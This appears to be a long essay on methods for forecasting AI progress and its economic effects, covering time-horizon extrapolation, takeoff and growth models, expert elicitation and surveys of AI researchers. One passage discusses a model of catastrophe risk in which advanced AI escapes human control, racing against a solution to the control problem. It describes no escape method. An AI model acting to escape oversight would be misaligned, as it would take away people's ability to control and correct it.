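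The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, and a rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. METR assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. With the middle values of METR's ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At that pace, the increase takes 5.7 years and ends in autumn 2031. In the full simulation, the extra speed from automation must therefore roughly cancel the slowdown from harder problems and slower growth in inputs. The steepness of the S-curve matters much more, since the same calculation gives 3.0 and 8.4 years at the ends of METR's range for it.

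METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. That seems right for the mechanisms METR removed, but the similar dates are not independent evidence, because many of the parameters are educated guesses taken from other timeline models. METR also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Its own equations don't include a stall, so their output can't be used to estimate how likely one is. Hindcasting can't help much either, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

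Absurd inputs, such as the 15-nanosecond horizon, test whether a model's output depends on what it should. A strange result does not always discredit a forecast, because many useful formulas fail outside their normal range, but it matters more when the forecast relies on the feature that caused the failure. In the AI 2027 model, the fixed 45-month limit caused the failure and also shaped the early half of the actual forecast.

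A sensitivity test can cover a reasonable-looking range and still have no chance of changing the conclusion. The RE-Bench ceilings tested ran from 1.75 to 2.25, and none of them could have changed whether AI reached 1.5. It would have been better to find the ceiling at which the conclusion reverses and then judge how plausible that ceiling was.

### What if the events can happen in another order?

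A health-economics modeller tested the structure of the standard model used to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI. That model multiplied the probabilities of a chain of steps, such as the invention of advanced AI and its escape from human control. The modeller noticed that this leaves out timing. Researchers would prevent the catastrophe if they found a reliable way to keep AI under control before it occurred.

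In the alternative model, the outcome depended on which came first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to the control problem, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war. Each simulation drew dates for these events from a survey of people who work on AI risk. The modeller kept the probability of each step at its average value, so new parameters could not explain any difference. The estimated risk fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

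The survey's median dates were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution. A model that uses only the medians always puts the solution after the catastrophe. But if the two dates were independent and each had a standard deviation of 15 years, a solution due in 2060 would come before a catastrophe due in 2056 about 43% of the time. In the survey itself, about 20% of respondents expected the solution first.

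Not all of the reduction is good news, because some of the probability moved to nuclear war and other disasters that would come before an AI catastrophe. The modeller also does not claim that the race is better than the chain in every way. The race treats the solution as a single discovery that mainly needs time, but the real limit might be money or expertise. The older chain avoids this possible error because it does not model how a solution comes about.

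## Economic growth as shared cause, constraint and result

The two dates in that race may also be correlated. If technology in general advances faster than expected, an AI catastrophe and a solution to the control problem could both come early, and a simulation that draws the dates independently will leave out this correlation. Economic growth can similarly link many inputs to an AI forecast, since a richer world can pay for more chips, researchers and power stations at once. Growth also limits how much anyone can spend on them, and AI may itself change how fast the economy grows.

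### The Uncertain Future

An early web tool, The Uncertain Future, had this problem with nearly all its inputs. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon et al., 2009) describes how users drew separate probability distributions for how long Moore's law would last, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and how likely nuclear war or a similar disaster was. The tool combined these into a timeline for human-level AI, and could fill in an expert's view wherever a user had none. For many users, the scenario they had thought most likely received less than half of the total probability.

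Rayhawk and colleagues used a continuous-time Bayes net, a diagram that specifies which events change the rate at which other events occur. Users could change the numbers in it but not the connections. For example, enhanced human intelligence sped up AI research in the model but had no effect on the risk of disaster or on further enhancement.

The preset views on Moore's law show how much can depend on translating an expert's words into a model. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior vice president at Intel, predicted in 2008 that the trend would continue through 2029. The tool defined the trend as computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, said in 2005 that the industry had 10 to 20 years before transistors reached a fundamental limit. The tool represented this as computing power per dollar leveling off around 2015 or 2025.

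Price-performance has not levelled off. Epoch AI's figures show it doubling about every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning, and about every 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023. Gelsinger has therefore been closer than Moore so far, though a doubling every 2.1 years gives a 28-fold gain in a decade, compared with 100-fold at his pace. Moore's statement was reasonable, but it was about transistor size, which is only one source of gains in price-performance. The preset made a poor forecast by applying his statement to price-performance as a whole.

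The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that the tool treated a user's uncertainty about each input as independent of the rest. In its example, discovering that a brain simulation works only if it copies every neuron would raise the estimates of both the hardware and the scanning technology required. It also mentions an unknown general rate of progress in society. If society progresses faster or slower than a user expects, all the technologies arrive earlier or later together. The tool therefore gave too little probability to both very early AI and long stagnation.

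### Four factors and one shared cause

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecast multiplies four factors, such as spending, operations per dollar, the efficiency of algorithms, and the share of all computing power that goes into one training run. Each is uncertain by a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale the factors add, and if every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

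4 + 12ρ,

because there are six pairs and each counts twice.

| Correlation between factors | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 90% range, either side of the median | Chance of falling short by a factor of 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | a factor of about 2,000 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | a factor of about 160,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.0 | a factor of about 4 million | 16% |

The median is the same in every row, so a forecaster who checks only the median will not notice the mistake.

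One shared variable is enough to produce the correlation of 0.5. Suppose the logarithm of each factor is G + e, where G is the effect of general economic growth, the same for all four factors, and e is a separate surprise for each factor. G plays the same role here as the coin's bias in the bent coin example. If G and e each have a variance of 0.5, every factor has a variance of 1, and any two factors have a correlation of 0.5 because they share G. The total is 4G plus the four surprises, so its variance is 16 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 10, and G accounts for 80% of it.

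Including G in the model is better than entering a correlation directly, because it shows what a forecaster could learn. Learning only G would reduce the standard deviation from 3.2 orders of magnitude to 1.4. Measuring only one of the four factors exactly would reduce it to 1.9, since that factor also provides information about growth. If the factors were independent, the same measurement would reduce it only from 2.0 to 1.7.

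Growth can also push factors in opposite directions. An investment boom raises spending on chips, but it may also raise their price, so that each dollar buys fewer operations. If G enters one of the four factors with a minus sign, the total contains only 2G, and the variance falls to 4, the same as with independent factors. A forecaster therefore needs to work out the sign of each link before assuming that a shared cause widens the range.

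### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

Investment in AI is still a small share of world output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of an economic model described below, implies that investment in computing power for AI was about 0.2% of world output in March 2025, since it puts 10% of output at about 50 times that investment. Epoch AI's chip data suggest that the computing power sold has since grown 2.5-fold a year and the amount each dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year, so spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. That would put the share at roughly half a percent at the end of 2026.

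If spending kept growing at the same pace and world output grew 3% a year, spending's share of output would reach 10% in about six years and 100% in about eleven. Spending growth therefore has to slow by the late 2030s unless output begins to grow much faster. This limit is separate from the physical limits on hardware and will probably apply sooner.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that once spending on the largest training run reaches about 1% of world output, it can grow only as fast as output. If chips continued to improve by 49% a year, training compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a quarter of the recent rate.

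### If compute growth halves

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out in November 2025 what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, E is experimental compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

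The derivation takes three steps.

1. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute, A × C, rises by 1%. The growth rate of Y is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
2. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. While compute grows as fast as it does now, half of any gap closes within months.
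3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate. The growth rate of Y is therefore γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of research compute.

Both the horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, γ is about 0.45 and λ/β is about 0.95, so the horizon grows nearly 90% as fast as compute.

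They then applied the result to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. For example, if growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 is delayed by one year and a milestone due in 2033 by five.

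To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same and mainly the compute differs. They used logarithmic scales and allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own level. A single slope for both families then explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. A curve in which γ falls as compute rises fits slightly better, and it lengthens the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

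Two model families are limited evidence, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the logarithms of any two quantities that grow at constant rates are linearly related, whether or not one causes the other. The record has also become less consistent, because METR's doubling time has shortened since 2023 but Epoch AI finds no matching acceleration in frontier training compute.

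The most doubtful assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such acceleration. They also tried including human researchers as an input, using the 1.6-fold yearly growth in their number at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then lowered the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

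Under the same extended formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on trend. No company could hire at that rate, but AI might supply the labour for a time. METR's finding that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was in 2025. The estimated delays therefore seem reasonable if AI helps little with research, but probably too long given how much it helps now.

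### When AI pays for more AI

Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute from a company's projections. Davidson's model calculates the path within the simulation, because AI raises output and output pays for more AI. Each time step has four parts.

1. Multiply the quality of software, operations per dollar and dollars spent on the largest training run to get its effective compute.
2. Read off the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's central case this is 20% at 10³² operations and 100% at 10³⁶, counted in operations with 2020 algorithms.
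3. Calculate how much this automation raises world output and the amount of research on software and chips.
4. Update software, chips and spending, and start again.

Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. With central values for the inputs, it takes about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 years with it. When Davidson varied the inputs at random, the median was 3 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

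Part of the difference between 5 years and 3 years arises because the inputs depend on each other. The gap in effective compute between the 20% and 100% milestones is four orders of magnitude in the central case. But if full automation needs only slightly more compute than today's largest training runs, the gap cannot be that wide. Excluding such impossible combinations reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortened the result by about a year.

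General economic growth adds little to the acceleration in this loop. If AI raised growth in world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on training would grow four percentage points faster. But effective compute is already growing by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year at that stage, a continuous rate of 92%, so the extra four points would raise that rate by less than a twentieth. Nearly all the acceleration comes from automating research on software and chips. World output matters mainly because it eventually limits spending, and in Davidson's simulations AI usually reaches full automation before spending reaches that limit.

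Output plays a larger part in Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025). One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns the work of people, AI and machines into output. An imaginary planner then divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. With the default settings, the planner immediately invests enormous sums because full automation would be worth so much. Growth in world output rises from its usual 3% a year to between 2 and 20 times that rate.

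The paper divides the model's weaknesses into uncertain parameters and structural simplifications. One simplification is that no technology improves except AI. Many economists consider general technological progress a central mechanism, but the modellers left it out partly for mathematical reasons. For many parameter values, including it would make growth hyperbolic and future consumption infinite, and the planner could no longer compare one plan with another.

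An optional part of GATE represents investors' uncertainty about structure. The planner considers several curves relating compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but all except one level off before full automation. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance to a curve that stops at 30% of tasks and 50% to one that reaches 100%. Those odds can't change until AI automates slightly more than 30% of tasks, when the planner becomes certain that full automation is possible. Until then, the planner invests less than it would if it were certain, which slows automation.

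With this feature, only the planner is uncertain about whether there will be a plateau. The true curve in GATE always reaches full automation, so the forecast does not include a plateau. A forecaster who believed there was a 50% chance of one would have to run the model with each curve as the true one and then average the results.

### The argument from bottlenecks

The main objection to predictions of explosive growth is that output also depends on tasks AI cannot do. As automated tasks become cheap and plentiful, doing more of them adds little to output, and the remaining tasks limit growth. Economists call these Baumol effects.

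Davidson's model and GATE both include them through a parameter ρ, which measures how well plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. If AI automates a share x of tasks and the displaced workers move to the rest, output from labour rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because each remaining task gets more workers. With an unlimited supply of AI labour, it rises by

(1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ), where ρ is negative.

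The more negative ρ is, the tighter the bottleneck.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.5 (Davidson) | ρ = −0.65 (GATE) | ρ = −2 | Completely rigid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 8-fold | 5.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 1,000-fold | 345-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold |

These are upper limits on the gain from labour alone. Machines and buildings can also limit output. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold if physical capital did not grow.

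Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Baumol effects restrained growth in the GATE model less than they had expected. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They then changed the model so that firms could not capture most of the benefits of their research, investors doubted full automation, and displaced workers could not change tasks. With these changes, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated.

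They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years. Bottlenecks alone do not seem to explain a number that low. Even in the completely rigid column, automating 2% of tasks raises output by 2%, so in this framework Acemoglu's figure also requires that AI automate very little work or that displaced workers find nothing useful to do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many tasks AI will automate in a decade, and knowing ρ would not settle that.

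GATE seriously overestimates current investment in AI. Its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, when the actual share was around 0.2%. Accounting for investors' doubts and for benefits they don't capture lowers the model's figure only to 15%. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but accept that the model may be badly specified in ways investors can see. The planner chooses what would be best under the model's assumptions, which need not match what companies will do, and a forecast has to predict the latter. A model that is wrong by a factor of about a hundred in its starting year cannot predict when later developments will happen. Potlogea and Ho themselves call its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

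Recent work on the historical record points the other way from both models. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared two descriptions of productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The usual description has productivity growing by a constant percentage, while their additive version has it growing by a constant amount, so the percentage falls as the level rises. Bayesian model comparison favoured the additive version across countries and periods, even when they gave it a low prior weight. The additive version also agreed better with professional forecasts.

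The two descriptions are hard to tell apart over a decade but diverge over longer periods. If productivity is now growing by 1.5% a year, it will be 2.1 times today's level after 50 years under constant percentage growth and 1.75 times under additive growth. After a century the figures are 4.4 and 2.5. The case for explosive growth, however, rests on a break from past trends, which a finding about the past does not exclude. An earlier report from Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, explains that standard growth models typically turn explosive if capital can replace labour very effectively, because output can then be used to increase everything that produces it. Capital has not been able to replace labour that effectively in any economy in Jones and colleagues' data.

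### A smooth explosion

Over a much longer period, growth has sped up enormously. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single random process to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σY^(1+B/2)dW.

Y is world output, dt is a short interval of time and dW is a random shock. The constant s represents investment in future production, δ is a steady rate of gain or loss, and σ sets the size of the shocks. B determines the shape of the trend. Growth is additive if B is −1 and exponential if B is 0, and if B is positive the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a tenfold larger economy has a growth rate about 3.5 times as high.

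A shock in this model changes output itself, and later growth starts from the new level, as in a random walk. Because the growth rate also depends on the level, an early setback can delay everything after it. Roodman imagines an epidemic or a change in climate that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. To include parameter uncertainty as well, he simulated 10,000 futures, drawing new values for all the constants in each. In 2009, Rayhawk and colleagues had recommended this type of equation for AI forecasting.

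With B above zero, output can reach infinity at a finite date, as in von Foerster's population curve. Roodman's median date for this is 2047, or 2041 or 2060 with other choices of data, and under the model an explosion is almost certain to happen eventually. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that will matter by then, such as natural resources. When he let production use up resources in one simulation, output rose steeply and then collapsed to zero.

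The model wrongly treats long-lasting changes in growth as a series of independent shocks. If the shocks were independent, actual output would land above and below the predicted median in no particular order. Instead, it climbs steadily through the predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and falls steadily through it from 1960 onwards.

A rough calculation shows how far off it has become. Without noise, and ignoring the tiny δ, the time to the explosion is 1/(B × growth rate). With a B of 0.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 implies that the world economy was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.6% a year. At 3.6%, the formula gives a date close to 2070.

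The results also depend on how far back the data go and which measure of output is used. When Roodman added three estimates from before 10,000 BC, humanity had only a 2% chance in the model of ever taking off from where it stood a million years ago. When he fitted the equation to output per person instead of total output, the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BC. A model with one variable cannot describe thousands of years in which population grew and living standards hardly changed.

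### A staircase of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) explained much the same history without smooth acceleration by adding together several exponential curves, each too small to notice until it overtook the one before. With four curves, the average error was 1.8%. The best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%, though it had fewer constants to adjust.

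Hanson preferred a version with three modes and adjustable transitions. He combined the outputs x and y of an old and a new mode as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). The transition is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

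The transition to farming was sharp (a = 2.4), which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for land. The transition to industry has been slow (a = 0.09), perhaps because farming and industry helped each other.

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode arrived with a similar speed-up, the economy would double about every one to two weeks. Hanson's later version gives a doubling time in days. The date of the next mode is less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as earlier modes did, its successor would arrive in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode one uses as the guide and how one counts the doublings. Two of those dates had passed before Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

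In this model, noise is any deviation from the fitted curve, and it does not affect later growth. Hanson noticed fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years that the curves do not explain, but he did not model them. He estimated a range for the next mode by treating past transitions as draws from one distribution, but there are only two or three draws, and one of them is the growth of animal brains. He also chose the number of modes after seeing the data.

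Hanson tested the models on data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth. Neither model has fit the data since 2000 well. The three-mode version implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, the midpoint of a transition, when the growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates.

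| Model | Effect of a surprise | Growth in world output implied around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | permanent, and changes later growth | 6.5% a year |
| Hanson, four modes added | none on later years | 4.6% a year |
| Hanson, three modes | none on later years | 5.5% a year |
| Actual, 2000 to 2019 | | 3.6% a year |

All three overestimate recent growth, but this is stronger evidence against some than others. In Roodman's model, growth should already have been rising for decades before an explosion, so half a century of disappointing figures is direct evidence against the date it predicts. Hanson's next mode would start as a tiny part of the economy and give almost no warning, so growth statistics for 2026 would look normal. In his illustration, a new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, roughly from 3.0% a year to 3.2%. By 2047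 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

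## Asking experts for parameters, model weights and dates

Records of world output are not enough to determine whether growth accelerates smoothly or in steps, and the shorter records of AI progress leave similar questions open. Forecasters fill such gaps with human judgement. Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from experts. It makes the use of judgement more careful, but the result depends heavily on what the experts are asked to judge.

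### A growth rate, a weight or a year

A forecaster working on AI time horizons could ask an expert for a parameter, such as the doubling time; a model weight, such as the probability that the trend is curved rather than straight; or a date, such as the year in which AI will complete month-long tasks.

A question about a parameter should state the model it assumes, as in "If the trend is straight, what is its doubling time?" In principle, the expert's range then covers only parameter uncertainty. A range for growth over the next year also includes random variability. But an expert who expects the trend to bend upward may give a shorter doubling time to allow for the bend. A forecaster who then adds a curved trend to the mixture of models counts the bend twice.

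Even if experts gave a parameter's exact value, the right model structure would still be uncertain. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, kept the assumed learning rate fixed and varied how learning in one region or type of equipment spills over to others. This changed the cost projections materially.

A model weight expresses structural uncertainty, but only about the models on the list. If the expert has already seen the data, a forecaster who treats the weight as a prior and updates it on the same data counts that data twice. For example, an expert who starts at even odds and sees data that favour the curved trend by 3 to 1 would report 75%, and applying the data again would raise the weight to 90%. Epoch AI has collected subjective weights for a set of published timeline models. The medians of such models run from 2052 to later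 than 3000, so the weights largely determine the combined forecast.

An expert's forecast date combines uncertainty about random variability, parameters and model structure with the expert's interpretation of the milestone and guesses about wars, recessions and regulation. Two experts may both give a 90% range of 2029 to 2045, one because of possible disruptions and the other because they are unsure of the shape of the trend. Another year of benchmark results should change the second expert's range much more, but the dates alone don't show why each expert is uncertain.

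### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a six-step method at Delft for weighting experts by how well they do on a test.

1. Write ten or more test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.
2. Ask each expert for a 5%, 50% and 95% value for every test question and for every quantity of real interest.
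3. Count how many true answers fall below the expert's 5% value, between 5% and 50%, between 50% and 95%, and above 95%. The expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. Calculate a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
5. Calculate an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
6. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, set it to zero if calibration is below a cut-off, and average the experts' distributions for the real questions.

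For step 4, let s_i be the observed shares, p_i the expected ones and n the number of questions. The analyst calculates

2n × Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, an expert who has one answer below the range, four in each middle part and one above it scores 0.83. With two misses on each side the score is 0.10, and with three on each side it is 0.002. Information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few, so an expert cannot make up for a failed test by giving narrow ranges.

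The test measures the width and position of the whole range. It can't show whether an expert who fails it underestimated random variability, trusted a parameter too much or used the wrong model.

For AI, the method would need test questions that resemble the real ones, but Sarma and colleagues list resolved forecasts among the things the field lacks. Short-term questions exist, but forecasters' results on them are mixed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 panel survey in which benchmark results outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

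Success on such questions may also be weak evidence of accuracy on distant ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooke's weights would therefore have barely changed the disagreement about dates.

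The calibration formula also assumes that the test questions are independent, which ten questions about AI in one year are not, because a single unexpectedly strong model can push most of the answers above every expert's range. The ten questions therefore provide less information than ten independent ones would, and the test would score some experts too low and others too high. It would reduce this problem to spread the questions over several years and to include chip prices, revenue and electricity as well as benchmarks.

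### The earthquake procedure

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published its procedure in 1997, mainly for sites such as nuclear power plants. The procedure has four levels of effort, and a study at either of the top two goes roughly as follows.

1. The organisers define the output, such as the yearly chance that shaking at the site exceeds a given strength. They appoint evaluators and a peer review panel that follows the work from the start.
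2. At a first workshop, the evaluators identify the issues that matter most and the data they need. Everyone works from the same data.
3. At a second workshop, proponents of rival models defend them, and the evaluators question them.
4. The evaluators build a logic tree, a branching diagram in which each fork is an open question about a model or a parameter and each branch has a weight.
5. At a third workshop, the evaluators see how much each fork changes the hazard, defend their weights and revise them.
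6. An analyst calculates a separate hazard curve for every path through the tree, then reports the average curve and the spread around it.

The fourth step of the procedure separates random variability from expert uncertainty. Two earthquakes of equal size and distance shake a site differently. The models at the ends of the branches include this variability, while the forks represent uncertainty about which model is right. Evaluators, unlike proponents, should assign weights that represent the full range of technically defensible views, not just the view they favour.

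A simple tree for AI could have one fork, between the two growth rates that METR found for the time horizon, 1.86 and 2.79 doublings a year. Suppose forecasters want the probability that AI reaches a milestone eight doublings away within four years, which would take a 12-hour horizon to about 3,000 hours. If growth also varies independently each year with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the probability is 29% on the slow branch and over 99% on the fast one. Evaluators who weight the branches equally would report an average of 64%, and those who put 70% on the fast branch would report 79%. Publishing each branch's probability along with the average lets readers apply their own weights.

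A full study would be harder because the evaluators would all need the same data, and AI companies keep much of the relevant data private. The evaluators would also need to be able to argue for models they reject. That could be difficult because many of the best-informed people have publicly defended a timeline or work for a company whose value depends on one. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The workshops might at least show where their reasoning diverges.

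Slowness is another obstacle. A large SSHAC study takes years, whereas the AI Futures Project revised its timelines three times between April and November 2026. Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. A standing team could update only the tree's weights and parameters every few months and review its list of models once a year.

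SSHAC evaluators meet and argue, while Cooke's method can score experts without a meeting. Discussion lets experts share information, but it can also lead them to copy the most confident speaker. AI forecasters could use both methods, with Cooke's test for short-term parameters, whose true values soon become known, and SSHAC workshops for model weights, which no test can score soon enough to be useful.

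### How 2,778 researchers became one curve

Most evidence on what AI experts expect comes from surveys that ask for dates rather than for parameters or model weights. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest in a series of these surveys. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before took part, about 15% of those contacted.

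The survey asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. For both questions, respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

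Each respondent gave three probability estimates. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for occupations). Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable constants, to each person's three points, then averaged everyone's fitted probabilities for each year. The headline median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

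| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The medians moved 13 and 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey added four venues, but respondents from the two original venues had similar opinions. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, also ran a 2024 round. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed the results of that round as coming soon.

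A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it generally cannot match a respondent's three answers exactly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma distributions with curves that match every answer hardly changed the average forecast, because most of the gamma fits were acceptable.

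Adamczewski considers it more important to show how far the experts disagree. The narrow band in the survey's chart shows how precisely a sample of 2,778 people estimates their profession's average opinion, and shows almost nothing about how much they differ. When he combined the two questions, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%. The averaged curve therefore combines each person's own doubt with disagreement between people, and nobody can separate the two from the headline year.

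Differences in who chose to take part could also bias the result, though AI Impacts found little sign of this. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and people from that group were 84% as likely to take part. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

### Two questions, two different futures

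The answers depend greatly on the form of the question. The table shows the median answers that Adamczewski reports, before any curve fitting.

| What respondents had to supply | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 | 40, 70 and 100 |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for occupations) | 10%, 30% and 50% | 0%, 2% and 10% |

In the first row, half the respondents put their 50% date for every task within 20 years. To be consistent, they must also give at least a 50% chance that it happens within 20 years. If the respondents in the second row had the same opinions, their median for 20 years would be at least 50%, but it was 30%. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two forms at random, and with samples this large, chance can't explain the gap. In the averaged curves, the 50% date was 17 years away with one form and 34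 years away with the other.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Differences between the questions may explain the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that some respondents may have thought about adoption despite being told not to, but they say they do not know the cause.

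None of these explanations applies to the gap between 17 and 34 years, because the event is the same and only the form of the answer changes. Someone with even a crude model, such as a rate of progress and an endpoint, would give consistent answers in either form. Most respondents probably had no such model and put together an answer when they saw the question. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable, and the survey's history supports that description: between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

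The same survey used a third method, which came closer to asking for a parameter. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. If someone had seen 20% of the distance covered in 5 years, and there had been no progress before that, the rest would take another 20 years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about tasks and 93 for the one about occupations. This method has the advantage that respondents judge something they have seen, but it ignores acceleration, although 60% of them thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career.

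Changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because a constant framing effect cancels out when the same question is asked twice. The later of the two 2023 answers for tasks was 34 years, which is still sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Researchers clearly revised their expectations after ChatGPT, even if 2047 is a poor measure of what they expected.

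### A panel in spring 2026

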